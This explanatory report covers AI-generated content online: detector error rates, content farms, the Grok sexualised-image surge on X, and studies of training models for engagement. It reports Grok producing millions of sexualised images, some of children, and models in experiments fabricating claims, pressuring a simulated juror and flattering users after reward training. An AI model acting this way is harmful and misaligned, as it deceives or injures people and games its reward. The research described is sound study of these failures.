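"Main writer" is a loose description. With one detector, an article counted as primarily AI-generated if its AI-written and AI-assisted text together outweighed its human text. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that people may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article, which blurs the line between the two categories. The detectors rarely classified an article as mixed, but Graphite didn't test how well they handled AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

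The study counts each article once, however many readers it has. Graphite's earlier study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, comes closer to measuring what people see. It covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14% of the articles on those pages as AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. Among articles cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity, the figure was 18%.

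NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counts whole websites. It lists a site as an AI content farm if the site meets four criteria, including clear evidence that AI produced a substantial portion of its content. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that a new system had identified more than 3,000 such sites. Software from the detection company Pangram Labs flags candidates, and human analysts remove the false positives. The Decoder reported that the exact number was 3,006, more than double the figure a year earlier, and that it was rising by 300 to 500 a month.

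Better detection could explain part of that rise, since NewsGuard can count only the farms it finds. The count also doesn't measure readership, so three thousand sites could have a large audience or almost none.

The engagement study by Wu and colleagues gives an average AI score for LinkedIn posts rather than the share that are AI-made. The score rose by 0.114 from its level before ChatGPT, which could mean that AI wrote about one post in nine outright or lightly edited many more.

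### How detectors err

A detector can miss AI content or raise a false alarm about something a person made. The effect of false alarms depends on the base rate, the true share of AI content in the material.

Take a detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 posts of which 5% are AI-made:

- Of the 500 AI posts, it flags 450.
- Of the 9,500 human posts, it flags 190.
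- It flags 640 posts in total, and 190 / 640, or about 30%, are human-made.

The detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts as AI-made. Because human posts far outnumber AI posts, almost a third of the posts it flags are human. It also overestimates the AI share, giving 6.4% when the true figure is 5%. The table shows how the same detector performs when the true share is different.

| True AI share | Measured AI share | Human-made part of flagged posts |
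|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |

When AI content is rare, false alarms make the count too high. When it is common, missed cases make the count too low. If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the total:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For 6.4%, this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. The correction fixes the total but can't identify the 190 people the detector wrongly flagged.

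Graphite measured its detectors' errors, so its results can be corrected in this way. The researchers ran the detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT and got false-alarm rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. They also had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.07% and 2% of these on average. Correcting for rates like these barely changes the share of AI articles, from 49.9% to 49.6%.

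The correction matters much more for the Google results. The detector Graphite used there had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% and a miss rate of 0.6%. If those rates apply to search results, the AI share falls from 14% to about 10%. For articles in first place, it falls from 7% to about 3%, and people wrote more than half of the first-place articles that the detector flagged. The corrected shares are smaller, but they strengthen the conclusion that AI articles rank lower.

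Deezer's figure for playlists is even more sensitive to false alarms, because one flagged track is enough to count a person as having AI music. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 human-made track in 1,000, it would count about 39% of people with 500 tracks, all human-made.

Error rates also depend on the material. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a study from the University of Chicago, found commercial detectors much more accurate than open-source ones. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages and slightly more on short ones. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words written by 2026 models. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages when the model was given a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". They missed 10% to 18% when the model was given five passages by a particular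 author to imitate, including 24% to 29% of the scientific passages in that test.

Graphite's test articles came from simple prompts, so the low miss rates it found may not hold for AI articles made to imitate human writing. If the detectors missed 10% of the AI articles on the web, the true AI share would be about 55%, not 50%. Epoch AI also found that one detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 10% of human fiction, although the other two flagged none. A detector that works well on news articles could therefore miscount AI-written short stories.

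Video researchers have fewer tools. Stanusch and colleagues classified posts by hand because they found no software that could reliably detect the range of AI imagery on social media, where clips are often blurred or mixed with real footage. People can spot errors such as a hand with six fingers, but they tend to miss the best fakes. AI music is even harder to recognise, and in a blind test for Deezer with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people couldn't tell the difference. Hand counts of AI content may therefore fall as models improve, even if the true amount rises.

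### Which counts bear on the loop

Deezer's count of the AI tracks it receives, Graphite's count of web articles and NewsGuard's list of sites all describe supply. They show that AI has made it easy to publish in volume, but not whether ranking rewards the results. Supply can grow without help from a ranking system. Daily uploads of AI tracks to Deezer rose about ninefold after January 2025, although Deezer began keeping such tracks out of its recommendations that year. Deezer believes most of the uploaders wanted to profit from fake plays, but they may also have hoped for listeners on other services.

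On the web, ranking may have discouraged publishers from producing AI articles. Graphite suggests that the share of AI articles stopped growing because publishers found that such articles did badly in search. Graphite did not test this explanation, but its two studies are consistent with it. They found that AI wrote about half of new articles but only 10% to 14% of those in Google's results. Part of the gap arises because Google also shows articles from before ChatGPT, but even if half of the results were that old, AI's share of the newer ones would be only about 21% to 28%. Feeds may not discourage AI material in the same way, because they show whatever holds attention, while Google Search answers a query.

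Kapwing's tests and the AI Forensics audit measure what users might see, so they bear more directly on the loop, but they don't give the matching share of uploads. Kapwing reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but we can't turn that into a share without the total number of videos. If AI slop made up 20% of the videos available to show, a feed with 59% would mean that each slop video got nearly six times as many places as any other video. If slop made up 59% of the available videos, ranking would have made no difference to its share, and if it made up 80%, ranking would have reduced it.

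Even the right upload figure would only show whether ranking favours AI content over human content, not which AI content it favours. The AI content in a feed that is 59% AI could be mostly harmless cartoons, while in a feed that is 3% AI it could be almost all forged news.

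## What happened when one company ran both the model and the feed?

The model provider and the platform are usually separate companies, so neither can follow an output from the prompt to its last viewer. X was an exception in late 2025. It belonged to xAI, the start-up that makes the chatbot Grok, and Grok had a public account on the platform. Users could call on Grok in any thread, and its answer appeared there with any picture it had made. Within days of gaining a new photo-editing feature, Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day, a large share of them sexualised pictures of women.

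### From launch to restriction

X opened the editing feature on December 29, according to The Independent. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, dates the surge in interest to that day. It describes how users flooded Grok's account with requests to undress people in real photographs, including children, or pose them sexually.

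The Times took its totals from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. The daily average rose about 14-fold, from roughly 35,000 images to 490,000.

People in the pictures objected publicly. On January 5, one woman wrote that she had given no permission and wanted her picture deleted immediately. The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. On January 7 and 8, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features, according to Indicator's *Grok's mass undressing event isn't an aberration. It's the new normal*. Musk had written one post about the abuse, warning that anyone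 who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

X then let only paying users make images through Grok's account. The Times dates this to January 8 and most other outlets to January 9, perhaps because of time zones. The number of images then fell significantly. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

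X took eight or nine days after Musk's posts to require payment, and two weeks to announce the block. At the surge's average rate, each day of delay before the first limit added 490,000 images.

### Two counts of the sexualised images

The Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, one to identify images of women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand.

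The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that 65%, or about three million, of the 4.6 million images Grok made from December 29 to January 8 were sexualised. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, of which an AI tool classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they cover. The Times counted only women, while the centre also counted men and children and defined sexualised images broadly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre's definition covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and situations. The Times also intended its figure to be a conservative minimum. The different dates explain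 very little of the gap. The centre's period had about 200,000 more images, and even if all of them had shown sexualised women, the Times' share would have risen to less than 44%.

Chance explains even less. The margin of error for 65% of 20,000 randomly chosen images is about 0.7 percentage points, not counting mistakes by the AI tool. The estimate for images of children is less certain because the sample contained only 101. The centre scaled these up to more than 23,000, with a margin of error from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate, and the centre's category may be wider than the legal one. Even the low end would be about 1,700 images a day. Of the 101 images in the sample, 29 were still publicly available on X on January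 15.

Neither estimate gives the number of images made without consent. The centre did not examine the prompts, so its estimate of three million includes pictures of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. Indicator also noticed adult performers asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures to get some of the attention.

Still, sexualised images became much more common. Even if all 311,762 images Grok posted in the nine days before Musk's posts had been sexualised pictures of women, 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many. Other uses of Grok grew as well. About 1.6 million images were not sexualised even by the centre's broad definition, around five times the total Grok posted in those earlier nine days.

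### Request, result and example in one thread

To make and spread such an image, a person used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) argues that Grok's place on X combined these steps into one. The tool was part of the platform, the photograph was often already there, and Grok published the image in its reply.

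The same design made imitation easy. A content farm that wants to copy a successful video usually has to guess the prompt or buy it from a site such as Yapper. On X, anyone reading a thread could see the request and the result together and make a similar request in the next reply. They needed no followers for the image to be seen, because it appeared in a conversation that other people were already reading.

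This abuse differed from earlier abuse in its scale and publicity. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers the Times cites. A video takes more work to make than an edited photograph, so the totals are not directly comparable. But people had to seek out that forum, while X users could come across Grok's images without looking for them.

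Testing Grok on typical requests from early December would have given little warning, because the typical request changed within days. xAI was unusually well placed to notice the change because it received the prompts, made the images, and ran the platform that recorded the reactions.

### What ranking may have contributed

Requests surged after Musk promoted the feature, but the evidence does not show how much of the surge he caused. X had opened the feature only two days earlier, so its use might have grown quickly without him, and more people learned what Grok would do from news reports about the scandal. Copyleaks, a company that makes AI detectors, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on December 31, but that count does not show whether the trend began before or after Musk's posts that day.

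The evidence that ranking was a cause is weaker still. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted the images Grok posted, but not how many people saw each one or how many of those views came from X's recommendations. Bier's record doesn't show that ranking spread the images either, since engagement could have risen because of the images, outrage about them, or other news. Fake pictures about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, were also filling social media feeds around that time.

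Ranking could plausibly have helped the images spread. A request to Grok under a photograph is a reply, and X's 2023 formula favoured posts that were likely to get replies. If the system learned that a photograph attracted such requests, it would have predicted more replies and shown the photograph to more people. But X may have used different weights by January 2026, and separate filters may have held back some of the images. X could test whether ranking helped by comparing the images' views in the ranked feed with their views in the chronological feed, on profile pages and through links.

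The case is better evidence of imitation than of selection. Sexualised images of women were at least 41% of what Grok posted during the surge, so even a feed that showed Grok's images at random would have shown many of them.

### What the Delft researchers found after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026, after both restrictions had taken effect. They had asked X for research access to its data in late 2025, but X refused. Instead, they set up ten accounts to view Grok's public replies at random times of day and collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

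The researchers used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to flag 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to explicitly request an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher reviewed them all, to spare others from seeing the material, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. The wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent, since a user can lie about being the person shown, and a person shown in an image that someone else requested may have agreed to it.

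The true share could be higher. If all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures were abuse, it would be just under 6%. The researchers checked only 100 of the conversations the model had not flagged. If the model missed one case in every 100 unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would be about 4%.

The abuse continued throughout the five weeks. On most days it made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, with one peak slightly above 6%. Of the 839 users involved, the nine most active produced a fifth of the cases, about 34 each, and the 170 who did it more than once accounted for 56%. A small group can therefore produce much of this material, which is relevant to any cap on use. About 81% of the people targeted appeared feminine. The model classed 23% as private individuals, but it judged people's public roles correctly only about half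 the time.

It would be tempting to conclude that X's restrictions cut the abuse from 65% to 3%, but the figures measure different things:

| Count | Period | Material examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone, real or invented | 65% |
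| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit would count towards the 65% but not towards the 3%. If, hypothetically, only a tenth of the images the centre counted had met the Delft definition, the January share would have been 6.5%, and the fall to 3% would be about half instead of 95%. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, and they say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same. To find out, somebody would have to apply one definition to random samples from both periods.

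The restrictions reduced how many images Grok made on X, so the number of abusive ones could have fallen steeply even if their share had not changed. The Delft sample gives no total number of images for the platform.

### Investigations and lawsuits

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding them. The Commission also extended an older inquiry into X's ranking system to cover its switch to Grok-based ranking, according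 to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. That inquiry could produce the evidence on ranking that outsiders lack.

The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The case could take a long time. An earlier investigation under the same law took two years and ended with the Commission fining X €120 million. That fine concerned matters such as X's misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Musk is challenging it in court with the support of the US government.

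In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation on January 12. By October 14 it had gathered evidence that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom is now deciding whether X broke the law. It has narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X changed how it keeps pornography from children. The law covers X because users share content there, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that the law does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images. The same image can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether Grok made it in a public thread or a private chat.

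French prosecutors are pursuing a criminal case. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that they asked judges in May to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, after Musk missed a summons in April. The inquiry concerns alleged abuse of algorithms, among other things. Prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the images to inflate X's value, according to a March article in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to.

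Virginia and Oregon sued X and its new owner, SpaceX, on November 23, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. SpaceX had bought xAI in February. The states make a related allegation, that Grok's makers deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. If they are right, the pursuit of attention shaped what the model would generate as well as what the feed showed.

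xAI has put the blame on users. In July it sued one whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Its parent company nevertheless expects costs of its own. In documents for its stock-market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports.

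Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited websites of this kind were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One morning is too little time to judge the ban, but the visits show that demand for such images does not depend on X.

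### Sora, Vibes and the demand for AI-only feeds

OpenAI also ran both a model and a feed, but its app lost users. The app, Sora, opened in September 2025 and showed only AI-made videos. OpenAI closed it in April 2026.

Sora had plenty of videos. *Measured from the feed* recorded an average of about 61,000 public ones a day, and the visible prompts made imitation easy, as they did in Grok's threads. But a service's audience can shrink even when many people are making videos. Deezer has a similar imbalance between uploads and streams of AI music.

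The closure is weak evidence about demand for AI video in general. Users may have tired of the novelty, or preferred to watch the same clips on TikTok, where their friends already were. Cost may also have been a reason. At the list prices Stanusch and colleagues used, generating 61,000 videos a day would cost about $48,000 to $153,000. OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different, but a company that generates every video in its feed has to pay even for those nobody watches. TikTok does not pay to make the AI clips its users upload from elsewhere.

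Meta launched Vibes, a rival feed of AI videos inside its Meta AI app, in the same month that Sora launched. We can't infer from Sora's failure whether Vibes has kept an audience. Meta can promote Vibes to Facebook and Instagram users, so even a large number of visitors would not prove that people wanted an all-AI feed. The number who came back each week without Meta prompting them would be better evidence.

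People do watch AI videos in mixed feeds, as they did with *Fruit Love Island* on TikTok. Viewers of a mixed feed do not have to decide that they want AI content, and the ranking system can show each AI video to the people most likely to watch it, between posts from friends or favourite creators. An AI-only feed has none of those other posts, so people have to be persuaded to leave them.

Grok had two advantages that Sora lacked. Its users were already on X, and many of its pictures showed people they knew or followed. These advantages also made the images so harmful to victims. The 4.4 million images therefore show that people will use an image tool heavily when it is built into a busy social network, but they are weak evidence of how many would visit a feed of such images for its own sake, since many people who saw them had not asked to. Platforms could learn more about what viewers want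 by letting them hide AI content, as Deezer now does, and publishing how many choose to.

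## What happens to a model trained on what gets engagement?

A company that owns both a model and a feed can also train the model on users' reactions to the feed. Content farms mostly adjust their prompts and leave the model unchanged. Training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the change affects everyone who uses the model.

Audience reactions can enter training in two ways. A developer can directly reward a model for outputs that audiences prefer, and companies already do this with real people's reactions. Popular posts can also end up in a later model's training data, even if nobody meant to train on popularity. The evidence for this indirect route comes mostly from experiments and mathematics.

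### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested direct training for engagement on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the social media part of the study, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 different people scrolling through a feed. Each persona commented on both posts and picked one to like.

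El and Zou did this for 1,024 articles and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the posts that most personas preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles. Posts by the Qwen model trained with text feedback beat the original model's posts in 57.5% of comparisons.

GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation. The share of Qwen's posts it flagged rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the study's headline increase of 188.6%. Llama's share fell under the same method.

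| Model | Before training | Trained on preferred posts | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

After training with text feedback, Qwen's flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. The combined total rose from 97 to 106, or roughly 9%. El and Zou report an average rise of 71.1% across both models and both methods, but that figure averages percentage changes, and Qwen's are large because it started with so few flagged posts. Llama's posts still became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, so a model's posts can gain likes without containing more invented claims.

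GPT-4o flagged a post as "disinformation" only if it contained a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source article, so an invented quotation without a number would have passed. One flagged post changed the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from "at least 78" to 80.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of a life story. Qwen with text feedback again ended at 4.79%, but the untrained model's rate was 2.70% this time, so the rise was 77%. The untrained model had not learned from either audience, so the gap between 1.66% and 2.70% roughly indicates how much such low rates vary by chance. Across both models and methods, the average rise with this audience was only 9.2%. The results were more consistent for populist language in election speeches and misrepresentation in sales pitches, which increased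 on average with both audiences.

The simulated audience also made lying easier than it might be on a real platform. The personas saw the posts but not the article, so they couldn't check any numbers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrications. The study also compares trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen posts, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself, regardless of which posts were used.

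Only the sales task was checked with people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches by Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, though the choices covered only 49 pairs of pitches. The comparison does not test whether people reward deception, because GPT-4o flagged nearly as many of Llama's pitches for misrepresentation before training (2.28%) as after (2.60%), a difference of about three pitches in 1,024.

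A content farm could easily afford such training, since each run took one or two hours on a single high-end graphics processor. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### A test with jurors

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later experiment, though it is not a direct replication and the models it trained also date from 2025. It used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a newer, larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction. It worked from a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in conviction rose.

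The smaller of the two main prosecutor models faced a stubborn juror who began at a 10% probability of conviction. Training raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points, and the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not practised.

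Misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in belief, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could reinforce whichever were easiest for the model to find. The models also got worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, so not every false claim was a deliberate lie.

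Wei and colleagues limited the damage by telling the models which tactics were acceptable, showing them a few honest examples and deducting reward for dishonest tactics. With these measures combined, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as OpenAI's much more advanced GPT-5.5. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

Rewards can also discourage caution. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), simulated users who wanted encouragement gave lower rewards to replies that hedged or deflected.

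These experiments show that rewarding a model for audience approval can make it less honest. The size of the effect varies too much with the model, the audience and the task to use any of the percentages as a forecast for a real platform.

### Training on real people's reactions

Meta has trained a model on real clicks and put it to use. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Facebook advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta knew which text in each pair drew more clicks. It used these pairs to train a second model that predicts a text's appeal, then trained AdLlama to maximise:

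predicted appeal − β × drift from the original model − α × length

The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The drift penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Meta added the length penalty because the measure rewarded length, and the model tended to write texts that were too long.

In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view. The analysis centred on clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so it could not show whether the texts became less accurate. Advertisers could reject or edit every suggestion, a check that a fully automatic content farm would lack.

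OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. It believes all the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. Because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, their feedback probably amplified the shift. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it and OpenAI released it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem.

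A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a private reaction to a private reply, so it does not spread the reply the way a like can spread a public post. The case still shows that immediate approval from users can mislead even a developer that tests its models extensively.

### Popular posts as training data

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the indirect route with real Twitter posts. They defined junk as posts shorter than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. For comparison, they used posts longer than 100 tokens with no reactions. They continued the basic training of four small models, in which a model learns to predict the next token, on about 1.2 million tokens of one kind of post or the other. They then gave all the models the same brief training in following instructions.

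The models trained on junk did worse at reasoning and at using long texts. The detailed results cover one of the four models, Llama 3 8B. It scored 72.1% on difficult school science questions after training on the unpopular long posts and 57.2% after training on the popular short ones. On a test of finding the most common words in a long text, the scores were 83.7 and 52.3. The junk-trained model often answered without reasoning first, and it complied with harmful requests more often.

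Popularity had an effect separate from length. When the researchers ignored length and compared only posts that had more than 500 reactions with posts that had none, the gap on the science questions grew from 14.9 to 16.6 points. Length had more influence on the long-text tests and on harmful requests.

The damage depended heavily on the share of junk posts. When a fifth of the posts were junk, the science score was 71.2%, less than a point below the score with no junk. When half were junk, it was 69.3%. A developer's training data contains far more than tweets, so the extreme result is a poor guide to how a few viral posts would affect a model trained on a large collection.

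Training on tweets did some harm even when the posts were unpopular, lowering the model's score on the science questions by about five points from 77.2%. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found something similar in models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The models became less truthful, but so did models trained on Reddit posts, and to a similar extent. A researcher who only compares a model before and after training on viral AI posts could therefore mistake a general effect of social media text for an effect of virality.

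Xing and colleagues tried to repair the junk-trained model with ten times as many examples of following instructions. The model improved but remained 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. They did not try repairs on the scale of a commercial developer's training. The posts they used date from 2021 to 2023, so the results concern popular posts in general, not popular AI output.

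### Retraining on the outputs people choose

The image generator Midjourney usually makes four pictures for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each new model learns from the chosen outputs of the last. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, the rule for each output is:

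new share = old share × eʳ / (average of eʳ over all outputs)

Here r is the reward, or how strongly choosers favour that output. This is the selection formula with choosers' preference in place of views. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when models learn only from chosen outputs, the expected reward rises to its maximum and the differences in reward between outputs disappear. The model moves towards what choosers favour, although nobody gives it a score or tells it what the choosers want.

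If people see only a few outputs at a time, the change is slower. In an invented example, 1% of pictures are lurid, people choose from four at a time, and a lurid picture is three times as likely to be chosen as each ordinary picture beside it. The lurid share roughly doubles in each of the first few rounds, passes half in the seventh, and reaches 96% in the tenth.

Mixing in original data limits this. If each new training set is a quarter chosen outputs and three-quarters original data, lurid pictures settle at about 1.5% of output. They settle at about 8% when half the set is chosen outputs, and at about 56% when three-quarters is. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the original data, but only when chosen outputs are a small share of the training set. With four pictures to choose from, that share must be below a quarter.

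They illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, the model made 50,000 pictures and learned from 2,500 selected ones. When the selection favoured planes, the model made almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the selection favoured pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. The model still drifted towards some classes, because the classifier was more confident about those. When real pictures made up a large part of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose.

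A model can therefore pick up qualities that nobody chose, just as producers who copy a hit fruit drama may also copy its sexism. But if people consistently chose the most accurate posts, the same process would make the model more accurate.

Real choosers are less steady than the ones in this theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) added malicious choosers and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from them. On a platform, a content farm with fake accounts could do this malicious choosing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's tastes change along with the model and warns that preferences can drift while variety collapses.

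OpenAI has seen a harmless version of this loop in its own models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase came from a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but also favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

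The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training material and strengthen the habit. It removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Because an automated reward selected the outputs, this is evidence that the loop works inside a company, but not that public engagement drives it.

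### Why this is not model collapse

Model collapse is a different problem with a similar cause. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline in a model's performance as successive generations train on more and more machine-made data. This can happen even if nobody selects the data. Suppose one output in 1,000 is of some rare kind, and the next model trains on 1,000 random outputs. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of that kind, in which case the new model may never produce it. Over many generations, rare material disappears and the output becomes repetitive.

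Selection and collapse can both reduce variety, but they can have opposite effects on a rare bad output. Collapse tends to remove it because it is rare, while selection makes it common if people choose it often enough. A developer that tested only for loss of variety could miss a model that was becoming more lurid while staying varied.

Human data helps with both problems. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of real human data the standard protection against collapse. Researchers disagree about how much is enough. The review warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, while *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites work in which a large enough share of human data prevents it. Human data offers less protection against selection if developers choose it for its popularity, since the posts in the Twitter experiment were already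 harmful at high doses.

### What gets into training data

When collecting training data, many developers start with Common Crawl, the public web archive that Graphite also used to count AI articles. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. Developers also generally use versions filtered to remove duplicate pages and undesirable material such as hate-speech forums. A viral post may therefore be left out of the training data, but its text can still get in if a news site or blog copies it.

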